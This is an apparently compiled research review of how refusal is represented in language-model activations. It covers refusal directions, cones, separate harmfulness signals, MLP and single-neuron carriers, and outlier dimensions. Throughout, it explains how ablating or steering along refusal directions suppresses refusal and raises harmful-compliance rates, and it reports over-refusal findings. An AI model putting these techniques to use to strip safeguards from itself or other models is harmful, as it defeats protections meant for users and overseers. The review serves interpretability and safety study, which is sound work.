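# Do refusal behaviors depend on activations staying within typical norm and direction ranges?

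## Refusal, activations, and three ways to read the question

Refusal means that a language model declines a request instead of answering it. When a user asks a chat model how to make a bomb, the model normally replies that it cannot help, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Developers train this behavior during fine-tuning, after the model has learned to predict text, by rewarding useful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the model learns from people's ratings of its answers, and direct preference optimization, where it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The trained model still answers some harmful requests, and it also refuses some harmless ones that only look harmful, which is called over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a comparison of how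 different training methods build refusal, tests for over-refusal with 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts and notes that it is especially common in security work such as malware analysis.

By the time a model starts its reply, its internal state must differ between requests it will refuse and requests it will answer. That state consists of activations, which are vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. On ordinary text, activations occupy only a small part of the available space. A few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, are much larger than the rest. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive much of the model's attention regardless of their content. The vectors' lengths (norms) also change from layer to layer. The question is whether refusal works only while activations stay in that part of the space, and if so, whether their length, their direction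 or the whole combination matters.

### How a layer reads and writes

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the layers as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. These vectors have hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

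A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token separately. Both parts usually read a normalized copy of the stream. In the notation of Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, slightly simplified, a layer does this to a token's activation $x$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x}))$$

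After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. In a chat model, a few control tokens separate the user's message from the reply, and the last of these is the decision token. By that point the model has processed the whole request but written none of the answer, so researchers usually look for refusal there or at the control tokens just before it.

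### Length, direction and normalization

The norm of an activation is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates:

$$\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$$

Its direction is the vector divided by that length, $x/\|x\|$. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Doubling it to (6, 8) doubles the norm but doesn't change the direction. Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

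The typical norm of an activation depends on the model, the layer and the token position. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, observed that activations within one layer have roughly the same norm. Dang and Ngo found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, norms grow quickly in the early layers, settle in the middle and rise steeply near the output. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that norms were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma models, which they attributed to Gemma's different placement of normalization. The first token of a prompt had a different norm distribution from the other tokens.

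Normalization complicates any claim about length. Many current models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. It divides each coordinate by the root mean square of them all and multiplies the result by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

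The constant $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that implementations add to avoid division by zero. Now multiply the whole input by a positive constant $c$. The numerator becomes $c\,x_i$ and the sum under the root grows by $c^2$. Taking $c$ out of the root and canceling it gives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(cx)_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \varepsilon/c^2}}$$

which is the original output, except that $\varepsilon/c^2$ has replaced $\varepsilon$. Unless the vector is extremely short, the difference is negligible. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, has the same indifference to scale. The geometric version of this fact appears in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), which proves that every output of RMSNorm lies on an ellipsoid fixed by the gain alone. Attention and the MLP thus receive the direction of the activation and almost nothing about its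 length.

It would be too quick to conclude that length cannot matter. The normalized copy goes into the layer, but the unnormalized vector travels on down the stream, and the layer adds its result to that. Suppose a layer would have added $a$ to $x$. If someone first stretches $x$ by a factor $c$, the layer still computes $a$, and the sum is

$$cx + a = c\left(x + \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

The factor outside the bracket has no effect on the next layer, so the new contribution has $1/c$ of its former weight there. Doubling an activation therefore halves the weight of what the layer writes afterward, relative to what was already there, and the layer changes the activation's direction less.

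### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The standard way to look for refusal in the stream is to compare averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one mean activation from the other, at a given layer and token position:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

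This difference in means has a direction, the line along which the two averages differ, and a length, the distance between them. In this report, "refusal direction" is a convenient name for this vector. Because it separates harmful from harmless prompts, it may represent harm, danger or something with no simple name.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. With $v$ as the vector and $\alpha$ as its strength,

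$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

When $v$ is the refusal direction, a positive $\alpha$ pushes toward refusal and a negative one toward compliance. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, apply it in this way at every token, in the prompt and in the reply. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction and keeps the rest. With $\hat{r}$ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1,

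$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Arditi and colleagues found that ablating one such direction suppressed refusal in 13 open chat models and that adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

Both operations also change the activation's length, but by very different amounts. Ablation leaves a vector of squared norm $\|x\|^2 - (\hat{r}\cdot x)^2$, so an activation with a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction loses less than 5% of its length. Addition has no such limit, because the experimenter can make $\alpha$ arbitrarily large. This is one reason newer methods rotate the activation instead of adding to it. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) traces these methods back to Pham and Nguyen. A rotation preserves the norm by definition, but Dang and Ngo proved that the usual fast implementation of one such method, Angular Steering,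 changes norms even when the angle of rotation is zero.

### Counting harmful compliance

Nearly every experiment on this question ends in one number, the harmful-compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate. Researchers put $N$ harmful requests to the model, and a judge labels each reply:

$$\text{harmful-compliance rate} = \frac{\text{number of replies judged unsafe}}{N}$$

The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model, and the choice matters a good deal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, because it credits any reply without an apology in it, including nonsense. Their own judge, which was off by about 0.01, uses the formula

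$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A reply with no specific or convincing content scores 0, exactly like a refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, a study of how steering affects safety, go by a similar rule: their judge always labels incoherent or repetitive replies safe.

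The rate of harmful compliance is a sensible measure of danger, but it is less useful for finding out what refusal depends on, because a low rate can mean either that refusal survived or that the model has stopped making sense. Korznikov and colleagues found that harmful compliance does not always rise with steering strength, since very strong steering makes the text incoherent. Interpreting the rate therefore requires a separate count of actual refusals, as Arditi and colleagues report, or a measure of fluency such as perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly.

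### Three hypotheses

**The direction hypothesis** holds that refusal depends on how much of the activation lies along one or a few particular directions. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 preview of the work by Arditi and colleagues, gives the hypothesis's two main predictions: erasing the refusal direction from the activations should block refusal, and adding it should cause refusal. The hypothesis also predicts that vectors unrelated to refusal should damage it only to the extent that they overlap with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a correlation between this overlap and the damage.

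But "how much" could mean either the raw amount, $\hat{r}\cdot x$, or the share of the whole vector, $\hat{r}\cdot x / \|x\|$. Layers receive a normalized copy of $x$, so the share is closer to their actual input. Adding a large vector orthogonal to $\hat{r}$ reduces the share without changing the raw amount.

**The length hypothesis** holds that refusal needs activations of about the usual norm. In its simplest form, the norm itself would carry the signal, and harmful prompts would produce activations with larger or smaller norms than harmless ones. Dang and Ngo found similar norms for the two kinds of prompt at each depth in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A more plausible form says that the refusal mechanism was tuned to a certain balance between what is in the stream and what each layer adds, and that an unusual norm upsets this balance. Pham and Nguyen make a similar argument about steering in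 general, saying that large additions break the consistency of norms and in extreme cases produce gibberish. But gibberish counts as safe, so their argument does not by itself predict more harmful answers. If the length hypothesis is right, scaling an activation without changing its direction should change refusal, and restoring the usual norm after an edit should bring refusal back.

**The region hypothesis** is that the model learned to refuse from the whole activations that occurred in training, and may not refuse when an activation falls outside that region. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes the general worry that injected vectors disrupt the distribution of activations the model learned on. If the hypothesis is right, any sufficiently unusual activation should weaken refusal, even if its norm is normal and its refusal component is intact. But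 the hypothesis doesn't by itself explain why harmful compliance would rise, which requires refusal to be more fragile than the ability to write a useful answer. If unusual activations damaged both equally, the model would stop refusing but produce nonsense, which the judge would score as safe.

A paper can discuss regions of activation space without referring to this hypothesis. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering for harmless purposes moves harmful prompts toward regions typical of harmless requests. Those regions are ordinary, but an activation that moves there has lost what marked the request as harmful, as expected under the direction hypothesis.

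The predictions come apart when one changes a single property at a time:

| Change to the activation | Direction hypothesis | Length hypothesis | Region hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by a constant | No change, unless later layers have yet to write the refusal component | Refusal changes | Refusal weakens once the length is unusual |
| Ablate the refusal direction | Refusal disappears | Little change, since the length hardly moves | Little change if the result still looks ordinary |
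| Rotate it, keeping its length and refusal component | No change | No change | Refusal weakens once the direction is unusual |
| Add a large unrelated vector | Refusal weakens as its share shrinks | Refusal changes as the length grows | Refusal weakens |

The bottom row is a problem because it describes the most common experiment. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues added random vectors with strengths between 0.75 and 2 times the layer's average norm. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so the Pythagorean theorem gives the new length. At strength 1, an activation of average length becomes 1.41 times as long and turns by 45 degrees. At strength 2, it becomes 2.24 times as long and turns by 63 degrees, and the share of it that lies along the refusal direction falls to about 45% of what it was. Ordinary text would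 also rarely produce such an activation. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27% in the study's first version, and to between 1% and 13% in the revised abstract, but either range fits all three hypotheses.

Aparin and Gaintseva show how to pull length and angle apart. They write the edited activation as

$$x' = \beta\,\|x\|\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;u\right)$$

where $s$ is the direction of interest, $u$ is the direction of the rest of the activation, $\gamma$ sets the cosine with $s$, and $\beta$ sets the length. Changing $\beta$ alone tests length, and changing $\gamma$ alone tests angle. They applied this to truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models, but not to refusal. Simple classifiers that saw only the norm did little better than chance at detecting those concepts, while classifiers that saw only the direction did about as well as those that saw everything.

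Distinguishing the direction hypothesis from the region hypothesis requires one more control, because a rotation that preserves an activation's length can still move it into a region that activations rarely occupy. Activations are anisotropic: they vary greatly along a few directions and very little along most others. Two rotations through the same angle that preserve both length and the refusal component can therefore produce activations that differ greatly in how unusual they are. Both rotations should affect refusal equally under the direction hypothesis, but under the region hypothesis, the rotation toward a direction with little variation should disrupt refusal more.

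## Where refusal is carried in the model

An experimenter has to locate the refusal component of an activation to hold it fixed while changing everything else. Researchers have looked for it in directions, tokens, layers and single neurons. Most of this work starts from Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls refusal.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues used models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The difference in means is a different vector at each layer and each control token after the instruction, so each model yields many candidates. They tested these on separate validation prompts and kept the one whose ablation reduced refusal the most, provided that adding it caused refusal and ablating it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the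 layers, where a direction might only block particular words, such as the "I" of "I cannot". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen direction came from layer 12 of 32, at the token that closes the user's message.

Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token, but adding the direction only at the layer it came from was enough to cause refusal. Newer models respond to ablation in the same way. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) repeated the ablation on seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models as a baseline for their own work. The average harmful-compliance rate was 93%, according to a judge that counted only coherent replies. Average scores fell by 0.3 points on a general knowledge test and 0.5 points on a math test, so the models had not simply broken down.

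Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect, so their result establishes that a direction with that effect exists. It leaves open whether there are others, and whether this one represents refusal or something that usually comes before refusal.

### From a line to a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained other refusal directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they looked for vectors that would steadily raise the probability of refusal as more of the vector was added, and whose ablation would end refusals without changing replies to harmless requests.

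The trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B normally scored 70.8. It scored 63.3 with the difference in means ablated and 67.9 with the trained direction ablated. The difference in means therefore seems to include things the model uses for other purposes.

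Wollschläger and colleagues then trained several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1 together, so that any mixture of them with no negative weights would also control refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This set is a cone with the vectors $b_i$ as its edges. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although the weakest samples got worse as dimensions were added. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit leveled off at four dimensions.

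These cones are wide. Their edges are perpendicular to one another, so two refusal directions can have a cosine similarity of zero. The vector in the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with each edge.

Two perpendicular directions may still act on the same mechanism. Let $v$ be the difference in means and $r$ a trained direction perpendicular to it. Ablating $r$ doesn't change the component along $v$ at that layer, but later layers take the altered activation as input and may add less of $v$. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either vector reduced the cosine between the other one and the activations in later layers.

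They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence. It requires that ablating one direction leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting it and still controlled refusal better than random vectors, though each new one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means. Changing a prompt's text could also suppress the first of these directions, so inputs can move activations along it.

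However, Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions on the same target replies, and they had produced the refusals and harmful answers among those replies by steering with the difference in means. This may have biased the search toward directions that reproduce the effect of that steering. They mention the shared targets as a limitation and say that other, undiscovered regions may also control refusal.

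### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the decision token.

Activations clustered by the request's content at the end of the instruction and by the model's behavior at the decision token. A harmful request that the model answered lay near other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but near the harmless requests that the model answers at the decision token.

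*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers another possible explanation, that the model may have misjudged these requests. In that case, the decision token could still represent harmfulness, but with the wrong assessment. To test this, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the instruction, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction, measured at the decision token, generally left it at "No". Yet without the extra question, steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

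The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction, because "No" is a refusing word and a push toward refusal might preserve it regardless of how the model judges the request. Still, if the refusal direction mainly represented harm, some answers should have changed to "Certainly", and few did.

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its internal harmfulness signal largely intact. They built a detector from that signal, and in Qwen2 it recognized 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, recognized 17.8%. Harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between harmfulness and refusal as a weakness and describes a fine-tuning method that couples the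 two directions.

Arditi and colleagues measured their refusal direction at the control tokens after the instruction, where the models they studied have already begun to turn a judgment about the request into a decision about whether to refuse. An activation could therefore lose its component along that direction and still carry clear evidence that the request is harmful.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

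Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when they lack an ability the request requires or the question omits essential information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

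*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares refusals for lack of knowledge with safety refusals, using 213 matched sets of prompts and six models. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar than those for the matched control prompts. Any direction the two kinds of refusal share therefore can't be a by-product of similar prompt templates.

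Steering nevertheless gave nearly the same result for every category. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that each model refused 50% of each half without steering. Steering with most directions raised refusal of both harmful and benign prompts above 90%. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal to only 65% to 70% in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

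Some of this agreement is a ceiling effect, because the directions' effects can hardly differ once a model refuses nearly everything. But the trade-off between correct refusal and over-refusal was also similar at lower strengths. The directions differed most clearly in the wording of the replies they produced. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that the model is not human, and one derived from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

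Ablation gave less uniform results. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for core safety refusals, Qwen stopped refusing only 12.5% of the prompts it had previously refused, Llama 14.1% and Gemma 1.8%. Ablating a direction calculated from prompts in all 11 categories raised these figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating it makes safety refusals collapse.

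Suppose that each category's direction, scaled to length 1, consists of a shared part $c$ and a part $u_i$ of its own, and that all these parts are perpendicular:

$$d_i = c + u_i, \qquad d_i \cdot d_j = \|c\|^2$$

A cosine of 0.5 between two categories then means that $c$ accounts for half of each direction's squared length. Ablating a single $d_i$ removes only half of an activation's component along $c$. Averaging 11 such directions largely cancels their separate parts, so ablating the average removes about 92% of that component. This simple model may also explain why Arditi and colleagues, who averaged over 128 harmful prompts, found a direction that worked so broadly.

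Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break each activation down into a few active features out of many possible ones, and found more direct evidence of a shared part. A small set of features was active in all categories of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few. When they rebuilt each category's direction from its refusal features, the result typically had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original.

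Over-refusal may be spread across more directions than refusal of harmful prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts how many principal components, perpendicular directions ranked by variance, account for 80% of the variance in a set of activations. Over-refused prompts needed substantially more components than refused harmful prompts. This could mean that a more complex mechanism produces over-refusal, or only that the over-refused prompts were more varied.

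### From attention to the MLP layers

Directions describe what is in the residual stream, but not which parts of the network put it there. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured what each attention and MLP block adds to the stream. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their post-trained versions, which had learned to follow instructions and refuse.

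For harmfulness, they tested how well a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts using one block's output. For refusal, they converted the stream's current state $h$ into a score $z$ for each possible next token, and compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusing tokens with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of complying ones:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

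The change in this score across a block measures how much refusal the block adds. The average change on harmful prompts minus the average change on harmless ones shows how much of that addition is a response to harm.

Averaged over layers, attention output separated harmful from harmless prompts better than MLP output in all 36 models, and the gap was widest in the early layers. Base models already separated the two kinds of prompt, and post-training did not consistently improve this. After post-training, however, MLP blocks wrote more refusal in response to harm in all 18 models, and the median share of it coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Their selectivity for refusing tokens, measured against 16 control vocabularies, also rose from a ratio of 1.10, which is close to none, to 4.20.

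Weng and colleagues tested the connection between the two stages by intervention. They inserted attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the model's run on a matched harmless prompt, and then repeated this while resetting selected later MLP outputs to their original values. The table gives the number of refusals among 100 harmless prompts, with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Unchanged | Attention from a harmful prompt | Same, with MLP outputs reset |
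|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, the harm signal from attention caused refusals mostly through the later MLP blocks. In a control on separate prompts, resetting MLP outputs removed 27% to 83% of the shift in the refusal score, while resetting attention outputs at the same layers removed at most 19%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swap had no effect on refusals.

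The finding that refusal appears late depends partly on the measure. The score translates the stream into output words, so it can miss a refusal signal that earlier layers hold in another form. Arditi and colleagues, who deliberately excluded the last layers, found such a signal in the middle of Llama-3-8B. Both results make sense if the middle layers carry a decision to refuse and the late MLP blocks turn it into words.

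### Single neurons and redundancy

Kazemi and colleagues located refusal far more narrowly, in individual MLP neurons. In seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they identified neurons that respond strongly to harmful requests and decisively influence refusal. In the four Qwen3 models whose base versions were available, these neurons largely separated harmful from harmless prompts before any safety training, consistent with Weng and colleagues' finding for whole blocks.

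Neurons that can override a behavior aren't necessarily the only part of the model that produces it. Weng and colleagues found signs of such redundancy when they reset randomly chosen later MLP layers instead of the selected ones. In Gemma4-12B, resetting the random layers removed 74% of the effect in one direction of the swap and 84% in the other, compared with 82% and 87% for the selected layers. In Qwen3-8B, it removed only 30%, compared with 65% and 69% for the selected layers, so models may differ in how widely the effect is spread across layers. Joad and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which help produce refusal only after earlier features have been suppressed.

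Some apparent redundancy may not be real. The residual stream carries forward what each layer writes, so a direction written only once can appear at many depths. Finding refusal at ten layers is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than finding ten layers that can each produce it.

Whether refusal has one carrier or several affects how easily unusual activations could disrupt it. If refusal had a single narrow carrier, a disturbance that happened to hit it could stop refusal and leave the rest of the model working. With several carriers, a random disturbance would have to be large, or happen to affect the part they share, to stop refusal.

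### Nonlinear structure, size and reasoning

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal has a nonlinear structure, unlike the straight lines and flat subspaces used to describe it so far. They reduced the activations of six models with up to about 3 billion parameters to a few dimensions, then measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separated. On their scale, 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The best scores were between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, a linear method, and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP, a nonlinear one.

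The comparison favors UMAP because PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, which may not be the ones that separate harmful from harmless prompts. UMAP keeps neighboring points together, which tends to produce clusters. Some of the best separation also occurred very early, for example at layer 1 of 24 in Qwen2-0.5B, where differences in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts are a likelier cause than refusal. No intervention tested whether the nonlinear structure affects behavior.

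Wollschläger and colleagues changed the activations and measured the effect, so the interactions they observed are better evidence that refusal is more complicated than a set of separate directions. These interactions don't require nonlinearity, though, because a purely linear layer can read from one direction and write to a perpendicular one.

Larger models seem to have room for more refusal directions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the cones of larger models stayed effective at higher dimensions than those of smaller ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models can fit more separate directions because their activation vectors have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest).

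It is less clear whether larger models need more than one direction to account for refusal. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, an informal study by a single researcher, reports that ablating one direction did not remove refusal in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but ablating several did. Kazemi and colleagues, however, achieved high average compliance with a single direction in a group of models that included both. They switched reasoning off, whereas the informal study was about reasoning models and judged long replies. The directions may also have differed in quality, since the informal study's author acknowledges that its dataset lacks diversity.

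In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found refusal subspaces of several dimensions in both Qwen3, which reasons before answering, and Qwen2.5, which does not. A model therefore doesn't need to reason before answering to have multiple refusal directions. Winninger leaves open how the subspaces found by different methods relate to one another.

Reasoning changes the point at which refusal appears. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning text. The MLP blocks added little refusal signal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, then a large amount just before the answer began. A direction measured at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, might therefore miss much of the refusal signal. That could make a single direction look insufficient even if one measured at the right token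 would be enough.

### Direction without length

The direction hypothesis is well supported, though "the refusal direction" is only an approximation. Changing a few particular components of the activations reliably changes refusal, and many of the directions that do this share a common part. Harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens, so it also matters where they are measured.

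These studies were unlikely to detect an effect of activation norm. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the norms of the vectors, and ablation removes an activation's component along a direction, whatever the activation's norm. The score that Weng and colleagues used applies the model's final normalization to the residual stream before comparing words, so doubling $h$ barely changes it.

Steering changes the length of activations, but these studies used steering strengths only to produce a behavior. Joad and colleagues scaled their directions to length 1 and added them with a strength of 100 in Gemma, 15 in Qwen and 2.5 in Llama. Without each model's typical activation norms, we can't tell which change was largest relative to those norms. Wollschläger and colleagues mention that the model's output degenerates if a direction becomes too long, but they did not test whether the excessive length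 or the departure from typical activations is responsible.

Nor do the results separate direction from region. If one adds the full difference in means at the layer and token where it was measured, the average harmless activation moves exactly onto the average harmful one:

$$\mu_{\text{harmless}} + r = \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

That is a normal position for an activation, so the region hypothesis predicts refusal there too. Ablation is a less clear case because it sets the refusal component to zero, which may or may not be a normal value for harmless prompts.

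## Outlier dimensions and whether refusal uses them

Outlier dimensions make the typical range of activations very uneven across dimensions. The refusal direction could lie partly along these outlier dimensions, or they could change how later layers respond to the rest of the activation, including its refusal component. They also distort cosine similarity and variance, which many findings about refusal rely on.

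### How one coordinate makes unrelated vectors look alike

Take two vectors with 4,096 coordinates each, drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their cosine similarity is almost always within a few hundredths of 0. Now set the first coordinate of both to 64. Because 64² is 4,096, that coordinate adds as much to each vector's squared length as all the others together:

$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{64^2}{64^2 + 4{,}095} \approx 0.5$$

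The two vectors are now 60 degrees apart instead of 90, although they have nothing in common except one number.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in four early language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Following Ethayarajh, they measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens, then calculated how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to that average. One to five coordinates dominated the average. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of it. One coordinate in XLNet's final layer had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

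Newer models differ widely in how large their activation values get. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 models and found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In layers with extreme values, a few directions accounted for almost all the variance. Steering grammatical features such as tense was less effective in those layers, although classifiers could still detect the features.

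The distortion makes cosine similarity less effective in practice. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. The alternatives tended to outperform cosine by more when a larger share of an encoder's variance was in its most variable coordinate (rank correlation 0.86). Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's lost performance. Scaling every vector to length 1 did not fix the problem, so it comes from the vectors' directions, not their lengths.

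Refusal directions computed as a difference in means are partly protected from outlier dimensions, because a coordinate that is 64 on every prompt, harmful or harmless, cancels in the subtraction. If the coordinate varies greatly from prompt to prompt, some of it usually remains, since two samples rarely have exactly the same average. With 128 prompts on each side, as in Arditi and colleagues' study, the sampling error in each coordinate of the difference is one-eighth of that coordinate's standard deviation. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 64 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, the error in that one coordinate is about 8, as large as the combined error in all the others. An outlier could therefore appear in a refusal direction by chance.

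The size of an activation's component along the refusal direction is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that kind of input. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) applies a refusal direction derived from text to a model that also accepts images. Activations for both safe and unsafe images had a large component along this direction because all images shared an offset that pointed that way. Subtracting the offset moved the activations for unsafe images toward those for text prompts that call for refusal, and the activations for safe images toward those for prompts that call for an answer.

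### Removing an outlier

Deleting outlier coordinates can greatly worsen a model's predictions. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) disabled two of them throughout RoBERTa by zeroing 48 normalization weights. This raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling the same number of random coordinates left it at 2.00. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in larger models. At 6.7 billion parameters, a single text contained about 150,000 outlying values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting those coordinates to zero worsened perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random ones.

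Timkey and van Schijndel seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity do not dominate behavior. But each of their tests zeroed only one coordinate at one of the last four layers, where little of the network remained to be disrupted. They also compared a coordinate's share of the total effect with its share of the cosine similarity. A coordinate that contributes 99% of the cosine similarity can be important to the model and still have far less than 99% of the influence on its output.

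Zeroing a coordinate can cause damage even if the coordinate carries no information. In the example above, the coordinate fixed at 64 carries no information about the prompt, but it doubles the vector's squared length, so RMSNorm divides every other coordinate by 1.41 times as much as it otherwise would. Zeroing it makes the others 41% larger in the normalized copy, including their component along the refusal direction. It also removes a constant that was always present when the later layers were trained. Setting the coordinate to its average value instead would remove any information it carries without these side effects.

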